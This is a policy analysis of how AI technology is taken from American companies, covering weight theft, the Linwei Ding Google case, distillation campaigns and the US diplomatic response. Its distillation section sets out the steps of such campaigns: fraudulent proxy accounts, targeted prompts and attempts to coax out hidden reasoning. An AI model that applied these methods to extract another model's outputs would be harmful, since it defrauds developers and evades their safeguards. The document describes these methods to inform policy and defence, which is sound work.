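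A modern case needed hardly any technical skill. The head of operations at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. This was an insider's theft, but a hacker could have obtained the same information by reading the right emails.

Consistent with these examples, Kao and Tadepalli found that victims' revenue fell most in industries that spent relatively little on research. Their explanation is that such industries depend on a few established technologies, so losing one hurts for a long time, while a fast-moving industry would soon have replaced it anyway. The Gillis' argument is therefore convincing for stealth fighters but does not show that theft is harmless in ordinary manufacturing, where a rival may need only a product that is nearly as good and much cheaper.

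### The C919

The C919 is a Chinese airliner meant to compete with Boeing and Airbus. In 2009 its state-owned maker, COMAC, chose an engine from CFM, a joint venture of the American company GE Aviation and the French company Safran. Soon afterwards, according to NDIA's *How China Conducts Cyber Industrial Espionage* (2019), a group that CrowdStrike calls Turbine Panda began hacking to get CFM's data. Between 2010 and 2015 it broke into several suppliers, including Ametek, Honeywell, Safran, Capstone Turbine and GE, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. The 2018 jet-engine indictment covers some of these intrusions.

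Small thefts should have added up in this case if they ever do, because the hackers took information from the makers of different parts of the same aircraft, and a Chinese state-owned company wanted to build that aircraft. CrowdStrike called the aim of such campaigns "leapfrog development", according to Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019).

Nine years after the first intrusions, the C919 still depended heavily on foreign suppliers. CrowdStrike wrote, in a passage quoted by Security Affairs, that the aircraft could "hardly be seen as a complete domestic triumph". It began carrying passengers in May 2023 with CFM's engines. In 2025 the United States briefly suspended exports of those engines to COMAC, which would have put little pressure on China if it had had a proven engine of its own.

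Part of the difficulty is that an airliner's engine must pass years of safety tests. Stolen files may help a company design an engine, but the original maker's test results do not prove that the copy is safe.

The theft may still have been worthwhile. It could have saved China years of work on the engine it was developing for the C919, or helped COMAC bargain with its suppliers. COMAC could buy the foreign parts legally, so it was not in a hurry to replace them. Nobody outside China can say how far the Chinese engine would have got without the stolen data. But if the goal was to stop depending on foreign engines, China had still not achieved it a decade later, despite at least five years of hacking.

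### When small thefts accumulate

Thefts add up to the most when each one supplies something the thief still lacks. If a company has mastered nine of the ten steps in a process, a file on the tenth may be more useful than everything it stole before, while ten files on a step it already understands would add almost nothing. A victim may therefore misjudge a theft, because the missing step can look trivial to a firm that does not know what the thief already has.

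The recipient also needs enough skill to use the pieces, and the pieces have to reach the same people. If separate hackers sell files to separate customers, the files may never end up in one place.

The value of stolen technology also depends on how quickly it becomes outdated. Suppose a country steals one unit of useful knowledge every year, and all stolen knowledge loses a fraction *d* of its value annually. The stock grows towards 1/*d* units, the level at which each year's losses equal the new theft. However long the country keeps stealing, its stock never exceeds ten years' worth of theft if knowledge loses 10 per cent of its value a year, or two years' worth if it loses half. Glitz and Meyersson assume that stolen knowledge hardly loses value at all, which is more realistic for chemicals than for microchips.

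By these standards, the thefts from American companies before 2015 differed greatly in their lasting value. Westinghouse's pipe designs probably had lasting value, since reactor technology changes slowly and China was already building the same reactors with Westinghouse's help. The theft of SolarWorld's cash-flow figures could have seriously hurt the company in 2012, but the figures would have been out of date within a year or two. Some of the hundreds of terabytes that Mandiant thought APT1 had stolen were probably never read by anyone who could use them.

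## How is AI technology being taken, piece by piece or all at once?

A stolen AI model works even if the thief doesn't understand it, whereas hackers who copied terabytes of company documents still needed someone to read them. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. However, the best-documented cases involve other things worth taking from AI companies.

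| Target | Usual route | What the taker gains | What else the taker needs | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A break-in, or an insider who copies the file | A working model | Computing power to run it | All at once |
| Algorithms and code | A break-in, or an insider who copies documents | Shortcuts in building models and data centres | Chips, data and engineers | In pieces of very unequal value |
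| Know-how | Researchers who change jobs | Experience of what works and what fails | Equipment and colleagues | One person at a time |
| Model outputs | Questions sent through ordinary-looking accounts | Training material for another model | A good model of its own and the means to train it | In millions of small pieces |

### Stealing the whole model

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which makes them awkward to steal but not impossible. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She points out that a thief would get the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief could also modify the model or build on it.

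APT1 once copied 6.5 terabytes in ten months. At that rate, a three-terabyte model would take between four and five months to copy. The thief would gain almost nothing until the end, because a model does not work with half its weights missing, whereas half a set of pipe drawings may still be useful.

A team of government hackers might need only a few machines to run the model, but a company with millions of customers would need large data centres. In October 2025 the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

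Stolen weights also go out of date quickly. Chinese models have lagged behind the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the same commentary. A stolen copy of the best American model might put a Chinese laboratory about seven months ahead of its own work, but that advantage would shrink as the laboratory's models improved. The typical victim in 2014 took nearly seven months to notice an intruder. An AI company that took as long might discover the theft only after the thief had got most of the benefit.

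As of early December 2026, there is no publicly established case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). When Toner listed known thefts from AI companies for the Senate in April, none of them involved weights. Such a theft could have happened without becoming public, since hacked companies and governments have often kept quiet.

Strong defences probably don't explain the lack of known cases. In 2024 RAND found many ways AI companies could improve their security immediately, but said that stopping more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. RAND also drew up a five-level scale for how well a company protects its weights. In December 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable'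 to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic had conceded the main point in an August risk report, where it described security for its more capable models as not good enough. It also said that it had not designed its safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

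### Secrets that fit in a sentence

AI companies also have what Toner calls algorithmic secrets: the design of a model, the sequence of steps used to train it, and ideas for new research. Some fit in one sentence. For example, a message saying that a promising method stops working on larger models could save a competitor months of failed experiments, and a security team watching for multi-terabyte transfers would not notice it.

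In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company developed its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of that data could probably help train advanced models. She does not link either theft to China.

A company needs its own chips, data and engineers to use such secrets. Stolen chip designs are even harder to use, because few factories can make the most advanced chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns most of those factories.

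Researchers also carry secrets in their heads when they move to another company or country, which Toner says happens often. Much of this is legal, since people can't be expected to forget what they have learned. A newcomer who remembers which experiments failed can also tell colleagues which documents are worth reading. Hiring therefore adds to a company's absorptive capacity in a way that the information in a stolen document does not. But each move is an individual decision, so a government can't easily tell when ordinary recruitment has become a serious loss.

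### The engineer who copied Google's files

The most fully documented theft of AI technology was committed by an insider, Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

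The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. They covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and his application said he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he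 downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

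On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He had faced up to ten years on each theft count. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution and a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). By then Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

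The files may never have helped anyone. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer would be expected to say this, but even with the files, a company would have needed a supply of advanced chips, a lot of money and many engineers to build what they described.

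Ding's case also shows how hard it is to link a theft to a state. Investigators usually have to identify the thief from login records and malware. In this case they knew who the thief was and had his pitches to investors and his application to a government programme, but the judge still found the link to Beijing unproved.

### How distillation works

A company can train its model on a stronger one's outputs without breaking into anything. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the main methods. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, explain how Chinese companies get access. A typical campaign goes roughly like this:

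1. The company gets access to the stronger model. Anthropic does not sell its Claude model commercially in China, so Chinese companies buy access from proxy services that run thousands of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed these requests with unrelated ones to hide them.
2. Its engineers choose a skill that their own model lacks and write large numbers of prompts that call for it, such as programming tasks.
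3. They save the answers. They also try to get the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many American developers hide. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind answers it had given.
4. They remove duplicates and mistakes, sometimes with the stronger model's help.
5. They train their own model to imitate the answers that remain. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
6. They give their model harder problems and use the stronger model to grade its attempts. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

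When Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015, the "student" model could learn from the "teacher" model's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60 per cent chance of coming next in a sentence and another word 30 per cent. The student learns from those figures that both words are reasonable and which is better. If it is trained only on the finished sentence, it learns about the chosen word and needs many more examples to learn about the other.

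Outside customers mostly see only a model's finished text. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds no evidence that distillers have obtained models' full hidden reasoning or their probabilities for each word. CNAS warns that carefully written prompts can trick American models into revealing their reasoning, and cites a campaign, caught by Google, that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract it. Google's report shows that the senders wanted this reasoning, but they may not have obtained it.

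Distillation cannot copy a whole model, as Toner stresses, but it can speed up some stages of building one or let a developer skip them. Someone who stole a model's weights could do much more, because they could query the model without limit and see all its output probabilities, and nobody could cut off their access.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Because each account looks unimportant by itself, this is almost purely incremental theft, if it counts as theft at all.

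The companies wanted different things:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and the use of tools |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for its own model's answers |

They also followed American releases closely. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

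Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek probably used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. CNAS argues that a third of the total would still be larger "by orders of magnitude", but it would be about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek had under 1 per cent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which took most of the material.

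These figures cover only what one company detected. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of writing code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models, and as early as 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In June 2026 Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run the largest distillation campaign against Anthropic so far. The following month a White House adviser said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. By September a federal advisory covered six Chinese companies and the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

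There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place. But as Fedasiuk (2026) complained in August in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, the evidence of who was responsible had come from the American companies' own investigations. Those companies compete with the ones they accuse.

### How much does distillation help?

CNAS thinks the gains are large and that they compound. A model that has learned from good answers can solve more of the hard problems in the next stage of training, so it learns more from that stage. Its developers can then use its improved answers to train their next model, and if they publish the weights, other Chinese companies can learn from it as well. Because American data centres generate the answers, Chinese developers can also save their scarce chips for other work.

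Wildeford and Bearman add that developers increasingly use AI to do AI research. A company that distils programming skill today may therefore build its next model faster. But they call the size of the gain "unclear and disputed". Answers from another model can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training data and do not always improve the resulting model.

CNAS also argues that the gains from distillation must be substantial, because otherwise capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error". This does not follow if distillation is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions. A company could sensibly spend $4 million for a small improvement, or just in case its competitors were getting one.

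The other evidence on distillation is more useful. The research group Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular tests. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". CNAS notes that China has relatively few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its AI companies may be getting this data from American models.

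None of this shows how much worse the leading Chinese models would be without distillation. To find out, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs. They have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS acknowledges that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models do better in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies spend more effort on skills they can sell.

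Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He says DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot independently developed its method for running many AI agents together. Toner also doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Neither thinks distillation is harmless, and Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that use fraud to carry it out.

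Sokhansanj goes further and objects to calling distillation theft. The technique is common, and Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Sokhansanj also points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models although it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than its competitors did. This is a fair objection to measuring the benefit by the number of exchanges. But Anthropic's count leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI, so it does not show that DeepSeek distilled little overall.

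Sokhansanj argues that a model's answers are hard to treat as trade secrets when any customer can get them. Fedasiuk replies that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which a competitor can extract only by collecting answers on a very large scale. If he is right, a company could steal a trade secret by collecting millions of answers, even though no single answer is secret. They agree that the strongest case against the Chinese companies rests on the false identities and the evasion of bans, which ordinary customers don't need.

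### Do the small pieces accumulate?

In older industries, small thefts added up when the stolen material was something the thief lacked, reached people who could use it and kept its value. Distillation meets most of these conditions unusually well. A distiller can write prompts for exactly the skill its model is missing, while hackers usually have to take whatever files they find. The engineers who collect the answers can also work alongside those who train the model, which avoids the losses that occur when a spy agency passes material to a factory.

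Chinese AI companies are also well able to use stolen technology. Such technology helped East Germany most in industries already close to Western levels, and a laboratory seven months behind the frontier is much better placed than East Germany's chip makers were. But that laboratory could have developed many of the same skills by itself, so theft mostly saves it time.

These gains may not last. MiniMax's quick switch to Claude's new version suggests that the older version's answers had already become less attractive. If a country takes one unit of useful knowledge a year and all knowledge loses a fraction *d* of its value annually, its stock never exceeds 1/*d* units without compounding. If the knowledge also compounds, as CNAS describes, and each unit helps to produce *g* new units a year that the country would not otherwise have had, the limit rises to 1/(*d* − *g*), provided *g* is smaller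 than *d*.

If knowledge loses half its value each year (*d* = 0.5), the limit rises from two years' worth of taking to five when *g* is 0.3. If *g* reaches 0.5, the stock grows without limit, and above that it grows at an increasing rate. Most of the disagreement about the value of distillation is over whether *g* is small or close to *d*, and nobody has measured *g*.

The seven-month average lag does not show how far the gains from distillation compound. If they compounded without limit, Chinese companies might be expected to have caught up by now. But these companies have had far fewer advanced chips, and they might have fallen further behind without distillation.

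A company can also gain only so much by imitating its competitors. CNAS fears that China will become "an even faster follower", which is different from taking the lead. Copying apparently displaced some of East Germany's own research, and Wang's remark about shortcuts suggests that he sees a similar danger for China's AI companies.

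## Is the American response repeating 2015?

In 2026 the American government dealt with distillation much as it had once dealt with Chinese hacking. It publicly backed the companies' accusations, complained to Beijing and held back penalties that its officials had approved. By early December it had no promise from China like the one China made in 2015, and it was relying mainly on making the copying harder.

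### From a memorandum to an advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, issued a memorandum on the distillation of American models. It committed the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies, helping them improve their defences and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that the memorandum included no sanctions or other enforcement. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the measures reasonable but compared them to the ineffective ones Washington had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal complaint and told American embassies to raise the subject with their host countries.

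Some members of Congress wanted penalties. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a bill on 15 April that would have the government identify foreign entities that use "improper query-and-copy techniques". It would punish them through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by a wide margin, along with two other export-control bills, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

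The administration could use that list without a new law. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. But by June 2026 the administration had not added them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

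By delaying the listings, officials again put relations with China first, as the Treasury reportedly did in 2018 when it blocked sanctions over hacking. They may still have thought distillation important, since the committee had approved listing these companies as national-security risks. Listing DeepSeek might not have reduced distillation much. The list restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company, and a company that buys access to American models under false names is already evading such restrictions.

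In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration did not condone intellectual-property theft and was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting on real theft. That left some room for a bargain if the two sides could agree on what counted as real theft.

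On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their advisory on six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies reached American models by several routes and saved money by sharing bulk-bought premium subscriptions among developers.

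The advisory put the government's authority behind the AI companies' accusations, although the agencies may have drawn on the same companies' records.

On the day the advisory came out, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He was presumably trying to reassure them, but if distillation can never put China ahead, it is harder to argue that stopping it is worth a trade dispute.

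### Three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Washington summit on 24 September was the obvious occasion for a new pledge, since it came 16 days after the advisory. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's full list of outcomes, which includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. On AI, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The list does not mention distillation, trade secrets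 or theft.

Press accounts of the White House fact sheet describe the same two AI commitments and mention no promise about copying. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese list still calls it AI. Analysts quoted in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

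Perhaps American officials could use the incident channel to complain about distillation, much as the 2015 hotline was meant for disputes over requests for help. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the fact sheet does not define an incident, so it does not rule this out. But before the summit the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which suggests they had emergencies in mind. Kratsios also warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so the administration is unlikely to want the talks to produce many rules.

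On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug, warm words and a request from Trump that China buy more from American farmers, but mentions no commitment on copying. *Xi projects China's global influence after hosting Trump and Putin at APEC* (ABC News, 2026) reported "limited substantive progress" at the summit as a whole.

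That same day, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. It is aimed at Chinese companies, which had been using such data centres because they could not import the chips. In 2015 officials held back sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit, whereas in 2026 they let a measure that could affect most of China's leading AI companies take effect on the day of a summit. But the rule restricts Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models, so it gives them no particular reason to stop distilling them.

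### How China has answered

The Chinese government first denied the accusations. In April its embassy in Washington called them "pure slander". After the September advisory, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's progress in AI came from its own strength and self-reliance.

Chinese scholars have also defended distillation itself. The Fudan University commentary points out that it is a standard technique and that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the well-known models Alpaca and Vicuna partly from text generated by OpenAI's models. It accuses the Americans of a double standard, because American firms build on Chinese models too. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, admitted that its new model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

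The Cursor example is weak. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, so Cursor's maker did not need thousands of false accounts to get it. Anthropic is a better example for Fudan. In 2025 it agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading about seven million pirated books to train its models. When Anthropic complained about Chinese distillers, Elon Musk asked how they dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

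That lawsuit may also suggest how to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable distillation. In June 2025 the court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but it let the claims about pirated copies proceed. By analogy, training on a rival's answers could be acceptable, but obtaining them by fraud would not be. The White House memorandum comes close to this position, since it accepts that distillation has legitimate uses.

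Fudan University also argues that distillation cannot supply a model's basic design or make it cheap to run, and that DeepSeek developed its own methods for both. American sceptics such as Fedasiuk and Toner would largely agree. The commentary is less convincing when it cites the popularity of Chinese models as evidence that they are home-grown, because popularity shows that people find the models useful and cheap, not how they were trained.

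Other Chinese commentators expected little from the talks. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote in July that the summit would most likely produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not compromise on chips, and both predictions were roughly right.

### Does the 2015 pledge cover distillation?

If the 2015 pledge already covered distillation, Washington could accuse China of breaking it and would not need a new pledge. Washington would have to show that the distillation fit each part of the 2015 wording.

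The pledge covers "theft of intellectual property" but does not define theft, and the law on distillation is unsettled. The Next Web calls it an open question whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets under the American sanctions law that took effect in 2023. AI companies sell those outputs to the public, and the distillers often paid for them. The September advisory says Chinese companies violated the American companies' terms of use, but breaking a contract is not usually theft. The American case is strongest where a distiller tricks a model into revealing reasoning that its developer hides, because the pledge also protects "confidential business information".

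Distillation happens over the internet, so it literally meets the 2015 agreement's "cyber-enabled" condition. But the two presidents were talking about break-ins, and a distiller sends questions to a service open to customers. Using thousands of false accounts to evade a ban is closer to hacking than an ordinary subscription is. China could still reply that nobody had entered an American company's network.

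**"Conduct or knowingly support."** The American case is weakest here. Companies did the distilling, and the agencies said only that they had done so "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if the agencies are right, being aware of distillation is less than supporting it. Suppose a Chinese city pays for a laboratory's data centre and its officials read in the news that the laboratory distils Claude. The city is knowingly supporting the laboratory, but whether it is supporting the distillation is debatable.

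The advisory may have made this defence harder to use, because Chinese officials can no longer say they did not know. If Beijing keeps funding model training at companies it knows are distilling, the charge that it knowingly supports the practice becomes more plausible.

The 2015 pledge applies only when a government conducts or supports cyber theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages." The Chinese companies' purpose is plainly commercial, since they sell models that compete with American ones, but the Chinese government could say that it supports AI for reasons of national security, as the United States does.

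On the public evidence, distillation probably does not break the pledge, mainly because nobody has shown that the Chinese state conducted or supported it.

### Does it cover stolen weights?

If hackers from China's Ministry of State Security broke into an American AI company and copied the weights of its best model, a government would have used hacking to steal a closely guarded trade secret. Most of the agreement's wording would clearly fit.

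Whether stealing a model breaks China's promise depends on the purpose. If the ministry gives the model to a Chinese company that sells access to it, China has broken its promise. If the ministry runs the model on its own computers to look for software flaws that its spies can use, this is security espionage and does not break the promise. The stolen file is the same in both cases, and the American company would probably not be able to tell which had happened.

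The ministry could also start with the second use and move to the first. A Chinese company might train its own model on the stolen model's answers, using computers inside China, where no American company would see the traffic. This would be harder to detect than the use of a stolen engine design, because someone eventually has to build the engine.

If an insider carried a model's weights out on a drive, the theft would not clearly count as "cyber-enabled". The companion promise of 2015 not to misappropriate intellectual property would apply, but its wording is weaker.

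A pledge written for AI could close some of these gaps. It might forbid governments from supporting the use of false identities to collect a model's outputs, and from stealing weights for any purpose. The ban on false identities might fit what Chinese officials said in Chengdu about real theft, depending on what they meant by that term. The ban on stealing weights would require the United States to give up stealing Chinese models for security reasons, which American intelligence agencies would probably resist.

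### What Washington had in 2015

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Reports by security firms, then charges against five army officers | Reports by AI companies, then an advisory naming six Chinese companies |
| Leverage | Sanctions on about five companies, threatened but not imposed | Entity List additions on hold, and a chip rule already in force |
| Definition | Hacking for commercial advantage, with doubtful cases at the edges | No agreement on whether distillation is theft |
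| Deadline | One state visit | Three summits, with a fourth due in December |
| China's interest in agreeing | The army was already withdrawing from commercial theft | Companies still benefit from distillation |

The Americans are better placed than in 2015 only in their ability to expose who benefits from the theft. In the hacking cases, investigators rarely knew who had received the files. A company that distils a model uses the results itself, so identifying the distiller also identifies the beneficiary. Investigators still lack proof of the Chinese government's role.

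The United States also has more power to hurt Chinese AI companies than it had to hurt Chinese industry in 2015, because these companies depend on American chips. But it has not tied this power to copying, as it tied the threat of sanctions to hacking in 2015. The chip rule would put similar pressure on Xi only if Washington were willing to relax it in return for a promise. Washington has good reasons not to, since limits on chips slow Chinese AI with or without copying.

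China has more leverage than it did in 2015. Its trade truce with the United States lasts only until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel could put rare-earth supplies at risk. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the November summit, told Ng that a deal on farm goods would be easier than one on AI or chips, and that it could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. But if Trump seeks concessions on soybeans, he will have less to bargain with over distillation.

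The frequent summits make this worse. In 2015 a single visit forced the two governments to address the issue, but in 2026 another meeting was always a few months away, which gave each government a reason to avoid trouble beforehand and an excuse to postpone hard subjects. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the first three summits.

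China's willingness to agree may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Xi had never defended commercial hacking, but now he would have to give up a technique that Chinese officials and scholars have called normal. He would also want something in return. China's aims in April included looser technology controls and the removal of more than 1,000 Chinese firms from American lists, according to The Next Web. Granting these would be a far larger concession than postponing sanctions on five companies.

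His interests could change. If American companies distil Chinese models, as Fudan says they do, China's leading laboratories may eventually want protection too. Many of them now give their weights away, so they have less to protect.

### Making the copying harder

A pledge works only if the other side keeps it, but American companies can make distillation harder without China's cooperation. In early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they set up with Microsoft in 2023. When one company spots a suspicious pattern of requests, it warns the others, so a distiller who loses access to Claude can't simply repeat the method on GPT.

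This approach suits incremental theft. A few hundred exchanges from one account will never justify sanctions, but an AI company can close that account the same afternoon. Closing an account is a much smaller step than imposing sanctions, so it needs much less justification. The company does not have to prove who was behind the account, show that Beijing knew or settle whether distillation is theft.

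Defending against distillation has drawbacks. A company that blocks suspicious accounts will sometimes block honest users, and hiding more of a model's reasoning may make it less useful to paying customers. Companies also have to maintain these defenses indefinitely, because distillers can keep opening new accounts.

Each account a company closes slightly reduces what a distiller gets, but a single successful theft of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model. Even the leading companies cannot reliably keep out skilled government hackers, so a promise from China would be worth more for weights than for outputs, though it would also be harder to check.

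### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first public evidence that these measures were slowing Chinese companies appeared on 26 November, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article relies on anonymous people familiar with two companies and describes two different causes of the slowdown.

| Company | Effect of safeguards against distillation | Effect of limits on chips |
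|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Partly responsible for holding up GLM-5.5, a model planned for November | Could push the release from the end of 2026 into early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | None reported | Could stretch the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more |

Only the entry for Z.AI's safeguards describes something that had already happened. The new chip rule was a week old, so its effects had only been forecast. The forecast for Moonshot was based on the assumption that the company would lose all its computing power abroad.

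The evidence on safeguards is thin. Two people said that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only in part. A company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame its rivals' defences rather than its own mistakes. Before the chip rule, Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so it then expected a delay of about a month. These accounts are some evidence that the safeguards work, but not that they have slowed Chinese AI as a whole.

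Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (individual weights), about a quarter as many as the delayed model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Limits on chips had already caused at least one delay. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei chips. According to Uren, it had to go back to chips from the American company Nvidia, which significantly delayed the release.

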